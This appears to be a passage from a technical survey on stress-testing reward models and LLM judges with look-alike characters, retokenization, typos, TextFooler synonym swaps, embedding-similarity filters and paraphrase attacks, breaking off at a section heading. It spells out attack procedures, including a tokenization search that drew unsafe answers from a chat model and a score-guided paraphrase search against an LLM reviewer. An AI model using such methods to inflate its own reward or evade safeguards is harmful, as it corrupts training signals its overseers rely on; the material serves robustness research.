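Changing a given percentage of a text's characters disturbs it much more than changing the same percentage of its words. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one changed letter. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 text in which characters, tokens or words had been altered at a 5% rate, and compared its continuations with those it wrote for the clean text. On a scale where 0 means identical continuations, the difference was 0.54 for random characters, 0.21 for random words, 0.18 for random tokens and 0.13 for synonyms.

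Replacing letters with look-alike characters can produce a high edit count even though the reader sees no change. Computers store each character as a number called a code point, and a Latin "e" and a Cyrillic "е" have different code points. The sentence used earlier about water boiling at 100 degrees contains twelve e's. Replacing them all takes twelve character edits and alters seven of its seventeen words, yet the sentence looks the same on the screen. A limit of two character edits would rule out this change but allow one that makes the temperature false.

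Although the edit is invisible, it can still cause errors in code and mathematics, which Wu and colleagues leave out of their look-alike test. A Python program with a Cyrillic letter in one of its variable names may no longer run. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) replaces the digit 6 with a look-alike in a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. A person reads "6-gallon", but the language model under test took it as "8-gallon" and answered a different question. A human judge and a reward model could disagree about a response with such an edit because they read different numbers in it.

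A text's tokens can change while its characters stay the same. A tokenizer normally splits a string in one fixed way, called the canonical tokenization, but many other token sequences spell the same string. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) gives the example "Hotwire a car", which is normally split into "Hot", "wire", " a", " car" but can also be split into "H", "ot", "w", "ire", " a", " c", "ar". The distance between the two versions is zero in characters and six in tokens.

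Knowing that an edit changed only one token is little help in predicting its effect. Wolf and colleagues tested the language model OLMo-2-7B on twenty sentences. They split one token at a time into two, at each of 526 possible places, and measured how the split changed the probability the model assigned to a particular continuation. The median split lowered the probability by about 10% (0.11 nats, a logarithmic unit), and the worst cut it by a factor of about 56 (4.02 nats). In 39% of cases the probability rose.

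Changing how a prompt is split into tokens can also change a chat model's behaviour. An automated search over tokenizations got the instruction-tuned version of the model to give unsafe answers to 40% of 200 harmful requests. After Wolf and colleagues trained the model to respond the same way however the prompt was split, the rate fell to 2%.

All of this evidence comes from language models that write text; Wolf and colleagues did not test reward models. Since most reward models are adapted from language models, a similar weakness is plausible, but its size is unknown. Token boundaries evidently affect the verdicts of language models that serve as judges, which is a hint that they affect reward models too. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), splitting the judge's input into tokens differently is one of the most effective defences against attacks, although it also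 makes the judge worse on ordinary inputs.

Retokenization would be an unusually clean test of a reward model because the text stays identical, so its quality cannot change and does not need checking. The test is less realistic, however, because someone who can only submit text cannot control how the reward model's tokenizer splits it. Retokenized text could reach a reward model in RLHF if the training software passed the language model's tokens straight to it and the two models shared a vocabulary.

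### Typos at realistic rates

Some testers choose a budget to imitate ordinary noise. In reWordBench, one transformation swaps two neighbouring characters in 50% of words. Others substitute, insert or delete one character in 30% of words. In a 300-word response, the first makes 150 swaps, which count as 300 edits by Levenshtein distance, and each of the others makes 90 typos.

Wu and colleagues defend the rates by citing research that found readers cope well with misplaced letters. But a reader who can cope with ninety misspellings in a page-long answer would still almost certainly mark it down. At these rates, a tester can reasonably expect the ranking to stay the same, but not the score.

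The results for look-alikes and typos make an instructive comparison. Each cell gives a reward model's accuracy before and after the change.

| Reward model | Look-alike characters | Neighbouring-key typos in 30% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 90% to 59% | 91% to 87% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84% to 60% | 85% to 84% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 88% to 53% | 88% to 82% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 83% to 63% | 83% to 66% |

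The change that readers cannot see hurt all of these models more than visible typos did, and three of them much more. Tokenization is a likely cause. A Cyrillic letter in an English word forces the tokenizer to use rare fragments, whereas a mistyped word still breaks into common Latin ones. *TokSuite* reports a milder version of the same effect in models whose tokenizers keep whole words, which tend to be more affected by noise because one wrong character breaks up a familiar token.

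A tester can also keep typos out of the responses. Zang and colleagues put typos only in the prompt, reasoning that well-tuned language models rarely make them. Typos in the prompt cannot make either response worse as long as the prompt stays readable, so a loss of confidence is easier to count as a fault in the reward model. On chat prompts, 11 of the 26 reward models that Zang and colleagues audited became significantly less confident in the chosen response. When they replaced words in the responses with synonyms, 20 of the 26 became significantly less confident. This result is harder to interpret because a clumsy synonym can make a response worse.

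Noise also needs a limit on where it can be added. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adds typos to programming problems only in the docstring, the plain-language description of the task, since a typo elsewhere could break the program.

### What a guarantee would prove

A certificate is a proof that no text within a stated edit distance of the original changes the model's decision. The largest distance the proof covers is the certified radius. A certificate is stronger evidence than a failed attack, which shows only that one search found no text that changes the decision.

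One route to a certificate is to bound how far a single edit can move the output. For a reward model the bound would read

$$|r(x,y)-r(x,y')| \le K\, d(y,y'),$$

where $d$ is the edit distance and $K$ is the most that one edit can change the score. If the chosen response leads by 3 points and $K$ is 0.5, an attacker who edits one response needs at least six edits to close the gap.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues proved a bound of this form for text classifiers. Their best classifier for news topics labelled 74.8% of items correctly. They tried every one-character edit, which took about 29 seconds per item, and found that 62.1% of items stayed correct under all of them. The bound could prove this for only 38.8% of items, but took a hundredth of a second per item. For two-character edits, it could prove that 13.9% stayed correct.

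Training for the guarantee lowers accuracy. On film-review sentences, a classifier trained in the usual way reached 87% accuracy, but the bound could certify none of its decisions. Holding $K$ to 1 during training made some decisions certifiable but reduced accuracy to 67%. The classifiers are very simple networks that read one character at a time. The method does not extend to transformers, which current language models and the reward models built on them use. A transformer's output has no finite bound of this kind, and the proof does not yet cover tokenizers.

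Huang and colleagues get around this by treating the classifier as a black box. Their method deletes each word of the text with a fixed probability $p$, classifies what is left, and repeats this thousands of times. The label with the most votes wins. With $p$ at 90%, an edited word usually disappears before the classifier sees it. The chance that $r$ edited words all disappear is $p^r$, so the edits can shift any label's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. If the leading label has a share $\mu_1$ and the runner-up $\mu_2$, the winner cannot change within

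$$r=\left\lfloor \log_{p}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right)\right\rfloor$$

word insertions, deletions or substitutions. With shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is six words. Even a unanimous vote gives no more than six at this deletion rate. Because the shares are estimates from random samples, each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Huang and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a transformer. The median radius was two words for news items averaging 38 words, six for emails in spam detection, and eight for articles averaging 385 words in satire detection. Film reviews are about as long as the emails, but their median radius was only two. A single word such as "not" can reverse a review's meaning, so an accurate review classifier has to be sensitive to some one-word edits.

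That sensitivity is a problem for reward models because a certificate covers every text within the budget, including those whose quality has changed. In the geometry problem, changing two characters turns 76 into 90, or 90 into 76. If an attacker could edit both responses and swapped their answers, a sound certificate at a distance of two would guarantee that the reward model still preferred the first response, even though that preference would now be wrong.

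A useful certificate would have to cover a narrower set of edits, only those that leave quality unchanged. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) takes a step in this direction for models that rank documents by relevance to a query, which are closely related to reward models. It gives each word a list of permitted substitutes, makes many copies of a document with random choices from the lists, and uses the model's results on those copies to certify the top places in the ranking. The certificate covers every substitute on the lists, including any that change the document's quality.

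The closest result for reward models seems to be in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It derives a certified radius within which a response's score stays on the same side of the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The radius measures changes to the parameters in the reward model's last layer, so it does not limit the effect of a typo in the response.

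## Filtering edits with word and sentence embeddings

A meaning filter tries to measure how edits affect the meaning of a text, whereas an edit budget only counts them. The filter uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or whole texts so that items with related meanings get similar numbers. It compares the embeddings of the original and edited versions and rejects the edit if their similarity falls below a threshold. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues wrote to attack BERT and Shen and colleagues later ran on reward models, filters edits twice, once with word embeddings and once with sentence embeddings.

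### How TextFooler picks a substitution

TextFooler needs only the classifier's outputs. It works through a text as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label drops. Sort the words by the size of the drop, and leave out function words such as "the".
2. Take the first word on the list and find its 50 nearest neighbours in a word-embedding space. Drop any whose cosine similarity to the word is below 0.7.
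3. Drop any neighbour that is a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining neighbour into the sentence and compare the result with the earlier text, using a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Drop the neighbour if the similarity is below a threshold ε.
5. If any surviving candidate changes the label, choose the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

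To attack the chosen response in a preference pair, a tester replaces the confidence with the reward model's score and stops when the rejected response scores higher.

Ordinary word embeddings put "cheap" close to "expensive" because the two words appear in the same contexts. In step 2, TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are trained further to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each word still has only one position, regardless of its sense in the sentence. Jin and colleagues report that the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing someone the ransom money.

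Many researchers run TextFooler from TextAttack, the software library, and its version departs from the paper in several places.

| Setting | Paper | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity between words | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Minimum similarity between sentences | ε, with no value given | 0.841 on an angular scale |
| Text compared | The sentence | 15 words around the edit |
| Compared with | The original in the prose, the current version in the pseudo-code | The current version |
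| Part of speech | Must match | Must match, but nouns and verbs may replace each other |

According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the first difference arises because the paper gives 0.7, but the code that Jin and colleagues released, and some tests of it, indicate 0.5. A study that reports only "TextFooler with default settings" could therefore have used either value.

Two smaller settings matter for reward models. TextAttack's list of words that an attack may not change includes "not", "never" and "without", which blocks the crudest reversals of meaning, but it does not include digits. The sentence check also skips any text shorter than its 15-word window, such as the answer "Dolphin and shark.", even though a single bad swap does the most damage in an answer that short.

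### Cosine similarity and its scales

The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the original text has the embedding $u=(2,1,2)$ and the edited text has $v=(2,2,1)$. The dot product $u \cdot v$ is $4+2+2=8$, and both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is $8/9$, or about 0.889. The angle between them is about 27 degrees. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

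Some filters use angular similarity, $1-\theta/\pi$, with the angle in radians. The same two vectors then score 0.849. TextAttack's threshold of 0.841 on this scale corresponds to an angle of half a radian, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of 0.878). According to the comments in TextAttack, Jin and colleagues set this limit by mistake: they used a threshold of 0.5 but forgot to divide the angle by π in their code. With the division, 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees and rejected almost nothing.

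### One wrong word in a long response

Suppose an encoder simply averages the vectors of the words in a text, and suppose that all the word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Replacing $k$ of $n$ words with unrelated ones leaves a similarity of

$$\cos\theta = 1-\frac{k}{n}.$$

The table applies this to a single wrong word, using the reWordBench threshold, the TextFooler threshold and a stricter one from later work.

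| Length of the text compared | Similarity | Passes at 0.7 | Passes at 0.878 | Passes at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 0.667 | No | No | No |
| 15 words | 0.933 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 300 words | 0.997 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the 300-word response, an attacker could replace 90 words with unrelated ones before the similarity fell below 0.7. The similarities would be even higher for a real text because its words are related to each other.

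Real encoders are more complicated, but their scores behave similarly. Jin and colleagues compared the average similarity in each experiment with the average share of words changed. A straight line through the results explained 94% of the variation for classification and 97% for entailment. They took this as evidence that both measures work. The close fit also suggests that the sentence score added little information beyond the share of words changed.

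*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) measured how one factual change affects embedding similarity, using a small embedding model and texts averaging 116 words. Each altered text had one wrong fact, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium", and its similarity to the original averaged 0.992. The averaging formula gives 0.991 for one changed word in 116. The match is partly luck, since this encoder does not average word vectors, but both figures are above every threshold in the table.

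Comparing only a window of words around the edit removes the effect of response length, because one changed word in a fifteen-word window counts the same in a short answer as in an essay. However, this excludes the wider context. If a response gives a dose in its first paragraph and repeats it in its last, an edit to the second mention creates a contradiction that the filter cannot detect, because the first mention is outside the window.

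The filter's strictness also depends on whether it compares each new version with the original or with the previous version. TextFooler's threshold allows one step to turn the embedding by up to half a radian. Three such steps in the same direction would turn it by 1.5 radians, reducing its cosine similarity to the original to 0.07, but a filter that compares each version only with the previous one would accept all three. Real edits seldom all turn the embedding in the same direction, but the rule allows them to.

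The settings vary widely across published attacks. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, collected them for several methods that replace words:

| Attack | Encoder | Minimum cosine | Text compared | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.878 | 15-word window | Original |
| BERT-Attack | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.7 at most | Whole text | Original |
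| BAE | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.936 | 15-word window | Previous version |
| A2T | DistilBERT | 0.9 | 15-word window | Original |
| CLARE | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.7 | 15-word window | Original |

BERT-Attack's filter is far looser than CLARE's at 0.7 because BERT-Attack uses a low threshold and applies it to the whole text. The last column of the TextFooler entry does not match TextAttack's code, which shows how hard it can be to establish what a filter compared.

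### What human raters made of the edits

Jin and colleagues considered their sentence filter effective. In one review, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was used and with "diction" when it wasn't. But the filter stopped few attacks, raising BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews only from 6.2% to 11.5%.

Morris and colleagues checked the results with human raters in 2020. They collected successful attacks by TextFooler on BERT, and by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues on an older type of network. One TextFooler edit, for example, changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten people saw each original beside its edited version and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the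 genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues required.

Jin and colleagues got much higher ratings for their own edits, averaging 0.91 for short film reviews on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording of the question. People tend to call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

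They then looked for thresholds that matched human judgement. For words, they showed people pairs and asked whether swapping one word for the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. Using that word threshold, they generated edits at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate 100 edits at each, and chose 0.98. They measured sentence similarity with a version of BERT trained for that task. On a standard benchmark, such a model's scores had a correlation of 0.865 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.782 for the Universal Sentence Encoder.

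Morris and colleagues put both thresholds into TextFooler, added an automatic grammar checker, and ran the attack on BERT again.

| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 to 4.06 | 85.0% to 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 to 3.94 | 93.2% to 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 to 4.18 | 86.6% to 10.6% |
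| Entailment, SNLI | Not rated | 94.5% to 7.2% |
| Entailment, MNLI | Not rated | 95.1% to 14.8% |

The attack success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, mostly because of the word threshold. Without that threshold, the rate was between 53% and 87%. Without the sentence threshold, it was between 23% and 45%. Removing the grammar checker hardly changed the success rate.

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that really preserve meaning. But a filter this strict must also reject some good edits, and they do not report how many, so the attack may have failed partly because few edits were left to try. They also measured the fall in attack success on BERT classifiers in 2020. The fall could be larger or smaller for reward models, where a flip depends on the gap between two scores.

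### How many substitutions were synonyms

Chiang and Lee asked why the edits were so poor. They began with PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms by sense. PWWS draws on every sense of a word and does not filter replacements by meaning. It made 26,600 substitutions in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT news classifier. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense, such as "lineage" replacing "blood" in a text about a scientist who had tested blood for poison. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

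Embedding neighbours came out worse. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in TextFooler's embedding space, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one, while about 27 had no relation that WordNet records. This count probably understates the number of acceptable replacements, because WordNet's synonym sets are small and a word outside them can still be acceptable. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that nobody rated the unrelated words, though the examples they print are mostly poor, such as an attack that turned "Second Private Team" into "Second Privy Remit".

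The filters did little to catch changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of a news item with substitutes of a single type, then measured its similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and it mostly stayed above 0.80 even when the substitutes were random common words. Other encoders gave similar results.

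An important side effect of raising the word threshold, for reward models, is that it favours swaps like "market" to "marketed". A word's inflections tend to be closer to it in the embedding space than its true synonyms are. Chiang and Lee found many of these swaps in the output of the stricter attack built by Morris and colleagues, which changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted". The grammar checker should have caught them, but when Chiang and Lee deliberately broke an average of 4.37 verb forms per text, it found only 0.97 errors.

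People rating a response would mark it down for "Recall Voted", so a lower score from a reward model may be correct. Tightening the filter in this way preserves meaning but lets through edits that damage the writing.

### Thresholds in reward-model research

In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues measure similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder and set a threshold of 0.7. They apply it to word deletion, back-translation (into Spanish and back, five times), and back-transcription (into speech and back). If ten attempts all score below the threshold, they leave the text out.

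This threshold can hardly matter for word deletion. In the averaging model used earlier, deleting one of $n$ words leaves a similarity of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is above 0.7 for any text of two words or more. "Dolphin and." would pass with a similarity of 0.82. The threshold matters more for back-translation, because five rounds can change many words.

Shen and colleagues use nearly the same cosine limits to find prompts that differ in meaning. Their main benchmark, Contrast Instructions, tests whether a reward model can match responses to prompts that look alike but ask for different things. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and its partner asks for those in additive ones. The reward model should score "cyan, magenta, and yellow" above "red, green, and blue" for the first prompt. They find such pairs automatically by searching existing datasets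 for prompts with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.9 according to SimCSE, another sentence encoder. The upper limit is meant to exclude prompts with the same meaning.

A similarity of 0.8 thus counts as "close enough in meaning" in reWordBench and as "similar but different" in Contrast Instructions. The two rules don't contradict each other, because they use different encoders and texts. Two encoders can give the same score to very different pairs. Adeola reports that further training of one embedding model raised the average similarity of the same contradictory sentence pairs from 0.30 to 0.80.

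Even with the encoder it was set for, the band does not cleanly separate pairs that differ in meaning from pairs that don't. One published pair in Contrast Instructions consists of two tweets with nearly the same meaning, both saying that EJ Manuel will be the first quarterback picked. Human judges matched responses to prompts correctly in 82.8% of cases, compared with 53.6% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Pairs like these tweets may account for some of the human errors.

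### Newer encoders

The Universal Sentence Encoder dates from 2018 but is still in use. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attack on language models, rewarding it for damage to the target and for similarity as measured by this encoder. The attack maximises a weighted average of the two, so a large enough gain in damage can offset a loss of similarity, which a fixed threshold would not allow.

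Later encoders are better at many tasks, but tests from 2025 and 2026 found that they still have the old weaknesses. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models put the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and older types 51%. The test compares a question with an answer, so it measures a filter's sensitivity to numbers only indirectly.

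*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 29 embedding models placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a copy with an altered meaning. The altered copy was at least as close as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when it contained an antonym, 29% when it was negated and 21% when two participants had swapped roles ("the snake bites the tiger" became "the tiger bites the snake"). Results also depended heavily on how many words the paraphrases shared with the original sentences. On a combined accuracy measure, the encoder LaBSE scored 0.97 when the paraphrases reused most of the original words and 0.54 when they used mostly different ones.

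Adeola's experiment is a more extreme version of the second case. Each original had a copy with one wrong fact and a faithful rewrite in a wordier style. The rewrites had an average similarity of 0.827 to the originals, and in 99.6% of cases the copy with the wrong fact was closer to the original. Part of the gap is due to length, since the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. After Adeola trained the model to place the faithful rewrite closer, it did so in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%.

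*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a filter in working software that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The filter missed all 56 harmful edits in the test. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, above the cut-off of 0.60. A higher cut-off would not have helped much, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99 and the harmful ones between 0.83 and nearly 1.

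The same study found that the better encoders do detect reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But a single threshold does not suit all edits, because the best threshold for edits that keep most of the words differed from the best one for full rewrites by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and the task. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain. The finding still fits the other studies, and it means that a threshold suited to paraphrases will be too low for single-word swaps.

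Ordinary embeddings place sentences like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" close together. To try to fix this, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model.

### Calibrating a threshold

Published thresholds are unreliable for a new encoder, kind of edit or set of responses, so testers have to find their own. The following procedure extends what Morris and colleagues did.

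1. Take responses from the set to be tested and edit them in the way the attack will, with the filter switched off.
2. Measure the similarity of each edited text to its original, sort the results into bands, and draw the same number at random from each band.
3. Have people rate each edit against the condition the test needs. If the attack lowers the score of chosen responses, the question is whether the edited response is still at least as good as the original. Asking whether the two are similar would bring back the problem that Morris and colleagues found.
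4. For every possible threshold, work out the share of accepted edits that are invalid and the share of valid edits that the filter rejects.
5. Choose the threshold from these two error rates, and check it on responses that played no part in the choice.

Suppose a tester rates 100 edits in each of five bands. All the figures in the next table are invented.

| Similarity band | Valid edits out of 100 | Accepted edits that are invalid, if the threshold is the bottom of the band | Valid edits rejected |
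|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 80 | 20% | 69% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 70 | 25% | 41% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 50 | 33% | 22% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 35 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 20 | 49% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the filter accepts 200 edits, of which 50 are invalid, and rejects 105 of the 255 valid ones. If the tester can tolerate only 10% invalid edits, no threshold in the table is strict enough, because the top band includes edits that change a single number or reverse an instruction, which encoders fail to detect. The tester would then need another check, such as a ban on editing digits and negations or a human review of each flip. The rates also assume that all five bands are equally common, so if the attack produces mostly edits above 0.98, the tester has to weight each band by its share of the edits.

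Error rates are a better guide than the average rating that Morris and colleagues used. If two-thirds of the edits get a 5 and the rest get a 2, the average is 4, which meets their threshold even though a third of the edits changed the meaning. Their raters also often disagreed, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer for a typical text from the original attacks. If 20 of the 100 edits in a band are judged invalid, the margin of error on that 20% rate is about ±8 percentage points, even before allowing for disagreement among raters.

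Raw cosines can be easier to read after rescaling. *The Sound of Absence* (2026), a study of models that link text to audio, rescales them so that an unrelated text scores 0 and a paraphrase scores 1. This makes encoders roughly comparable, but it cannot replace the human ratings. Negated descriptions averaged 1.07, which put them slightly closer to the original than its paraphrase was.

The check on fresh responses in step 5 is easy to skip, but without it a tester may trust a rule that fails on other texts. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with the share of words in common, then applied it unchanged to two other sets of texts. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and on harmful edits, was 75% on the first set. On the second set, which came from a separate writing session, it was 53%, close to chance.

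## Using whole-response paraphrases

A paraphrase puts a whole response into new words. A good one keeps the content and reads as well as the original, which makes it better suited to testing a reward model than a typo or a synonym swap. But an edit budget would reject most paraphrases, and an embedding threshold set for single-word swaps would reject many faithful ones.

### What takes the place of an edit budget

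The number of word edits in a paraphrase is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. In reWordBench, one paraphrase turns "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." into "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins." This takes nine word edits, although the original sentence has only eight words. Another rewrite with the same meaning might take three or fifteen.

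The limits on a paraphrase depend in practice on the instruction, the rewriting model, any automatic check on the result, and the number of rewrites the tester tries. Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to keep the style and leave the meaning completely unchanged. Tamber and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B not to add, remove or change any information, to make the result read as naturally as the original, and to preserve any errors or unusual features.

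By contrast, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for wording that overlaps with the original as little as possible. In a manual check, one rewrite in 40 was invalid, and its prompt had a unique correct answer, such as the name of a country. The instruction is risky for such prompts because the model may replace the answer itself.

The kind of paraphrase requested can greatly affect the results. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that watch a robot attempt a task and score its progress from 1 to 5, in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. They paraphrased the task description and kept the video fixed, so the robot's true performance could not change. GPT-5.1 gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) in 15% of cases when they replaced words with synonyms, 20% when they restructured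 the sentence, and 30% when they described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse. Most models showed a similar pattern, although each kind of rewrite used a different set of videos.

Wu and colleagues apply their sentence-encoder threshold to back-translations but not to whole-response paraphrases, which they checked by hand on a small scale. Jeung and colleagues had three language models compare each paraphrase with the original and discarded it if any model found a difference in meaning. Comparison by language models suits paraphrases better than a sentence-encoder threshold, because sentence encoders often give a copy with one wrong fact a higher similarity score than a faithful paraphrase.

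### Rewriters that improve the text

Language models tend to write clean prose, so a rewriter may correct a clumsy response without being asked. Suppose a rejected response reads "Water boil at 100 degree in sea level and more low on mountan." A judge gives it 5 out of 10, and gives 7 to a plain but correct chosen response. The rewriter returns "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain," which deserves an 8. The paraphrase keeps the meaning but makes the rejected response better than the chosen one. A reward model that reverses its ranking is right, but a test that requires the ranking to stay the same will count this as a failure.

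Rejected responses probably have more faults to repair than chosen ones, so paraphrasing that polishes both will tend to narrow the true quality gap between them. Some of the accuracy a reward model loses on paraphrases then comes from this narrower gap rather than from a flaw in the model.

Tamber and colleagues address this problem by instructing the rewriter to preserve errors, but that instruction is hard to follow. A rewriter that replaces a misspelt word has to misspell its replacement about as badly. It must also leave factual errors in place. If the rejected response names the wrong state as the largest producer of peaches, a rewriter that knows the right one may supply it. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that a rewrite meant to vary only the style can inadvertently change the qualities that matter.

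### Results from a single rewrite

reWordBench paraphrases each text once, except in mathematics and code. Accuracy fell from 91% to 75% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and from 88% to 80% for InternLM2-20B-Reward. Typos in 30% of the words lowered the Skywork model's accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 16 for fluent paraphrases. The model may be sensitive to differences in phrasing that readers would consider equivalent. But typos damage both responses to a similar degree, whereas paraphrasing may improve one more than the other, so the larger drop does not necessarily indicate a more serious fault in the model.

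In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing had almost no effect. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs, each with a chosen response that meets one user's particular needs and a rejected response written to ignore them. To check that reward models were not relying on stylistic cues, they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrite every response with different vocabulary and syntax.

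| Reward model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on rewrites | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 67.2% | 66.5% | −0.7 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 65.8% | 63.7% | −2.1 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 62.0% | 62.8% | +0.8 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 59.5% | 58.3% | −1.2 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 68.0% | 67.1% | −0.9 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 59.7% | 60.0% | +0.3 |

Several features of the benchmark make stable accuracy more likely. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair, so paraphrasing had little room to improve their style. Ma and colleagues paraphrased only the responses, while Wu and colleagues also paraphrased the prompt. Models that start at 60% to 68% accuracy also have less to lose than models that start at 90%.

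The table also shows only net changes in accuracy, which can hide flips in both directions. The results support the claim that the models were not exploiting a telltale style, but they do not show that individual rankings stayed the same.

### The worst of many rewrites

A single rewrite shows how a reward model responds to a typical paraphrase, but an attacker, or a language model in RLHF, can try many and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose each rewrite of a rejected response shifts its score by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero. The table gives the chance that at least one rewrite outscores the chosen response, with the original score gap measured in standard deviations of the shift.

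| Original gap | 1 rewrite | 10 rewrites | 100 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |

At a gap of two standard deviations, the same reward model fails 2.3% or 90% of the time, depending on how many rewrites the tester tries. A report of a paraphrase test therefore has to give the number of rewrites tried, and to distinguish the share of rewrites that flip a ranking from the share of pairs in which at least one rewrite flips it.

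In the hardest setting tested by Jeung and colleagues, about 10% of paraphrases reversed GPT-5.1's verdict on the original wording, and 30% of videos received contradictory verdicts across the different wordings. Each video had around nine paraphrases, so if the reversals were independent, a 10% rate would have affected about 60% of videos. The lower figure suggests that the reversals are concentrated on certain videos, probably those near the boundary between failure and success.

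The share of contradictory videos also levelled off as the number of paraphrases grew. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it was 12.5% with three paraphrases, 28.7% with ten and 29.0% with fifteen. Ten paraphrases may therefore be enough to measure the effect of paraphrases from one generator, but not the effect of a search, which uses earlier scores to guide each new paraphrase.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) presents such a search. The target is a language model that reviews scientific papers, and the attack rewrites only the abstract:

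1. A second language model writes several paraphrases of the abstract.
2. The reviewer scores the paper with each version in place. The attack averages several reviews, since a single score is partly luck.
3. The second model receives the earlier paraphrases with their scores and writes new ones, following whatever patterns seem to score well.

The attack then repeats the last two steps. It needs only the scores, so the same procedure would work on a reward model.

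The search has the same weakness as other attacks that select edits by score. Some rewrites may score well because they explain the paper better, which deserves some credit, or because they claim more than the original did, which means they are no longer paraphrases.

### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrasing

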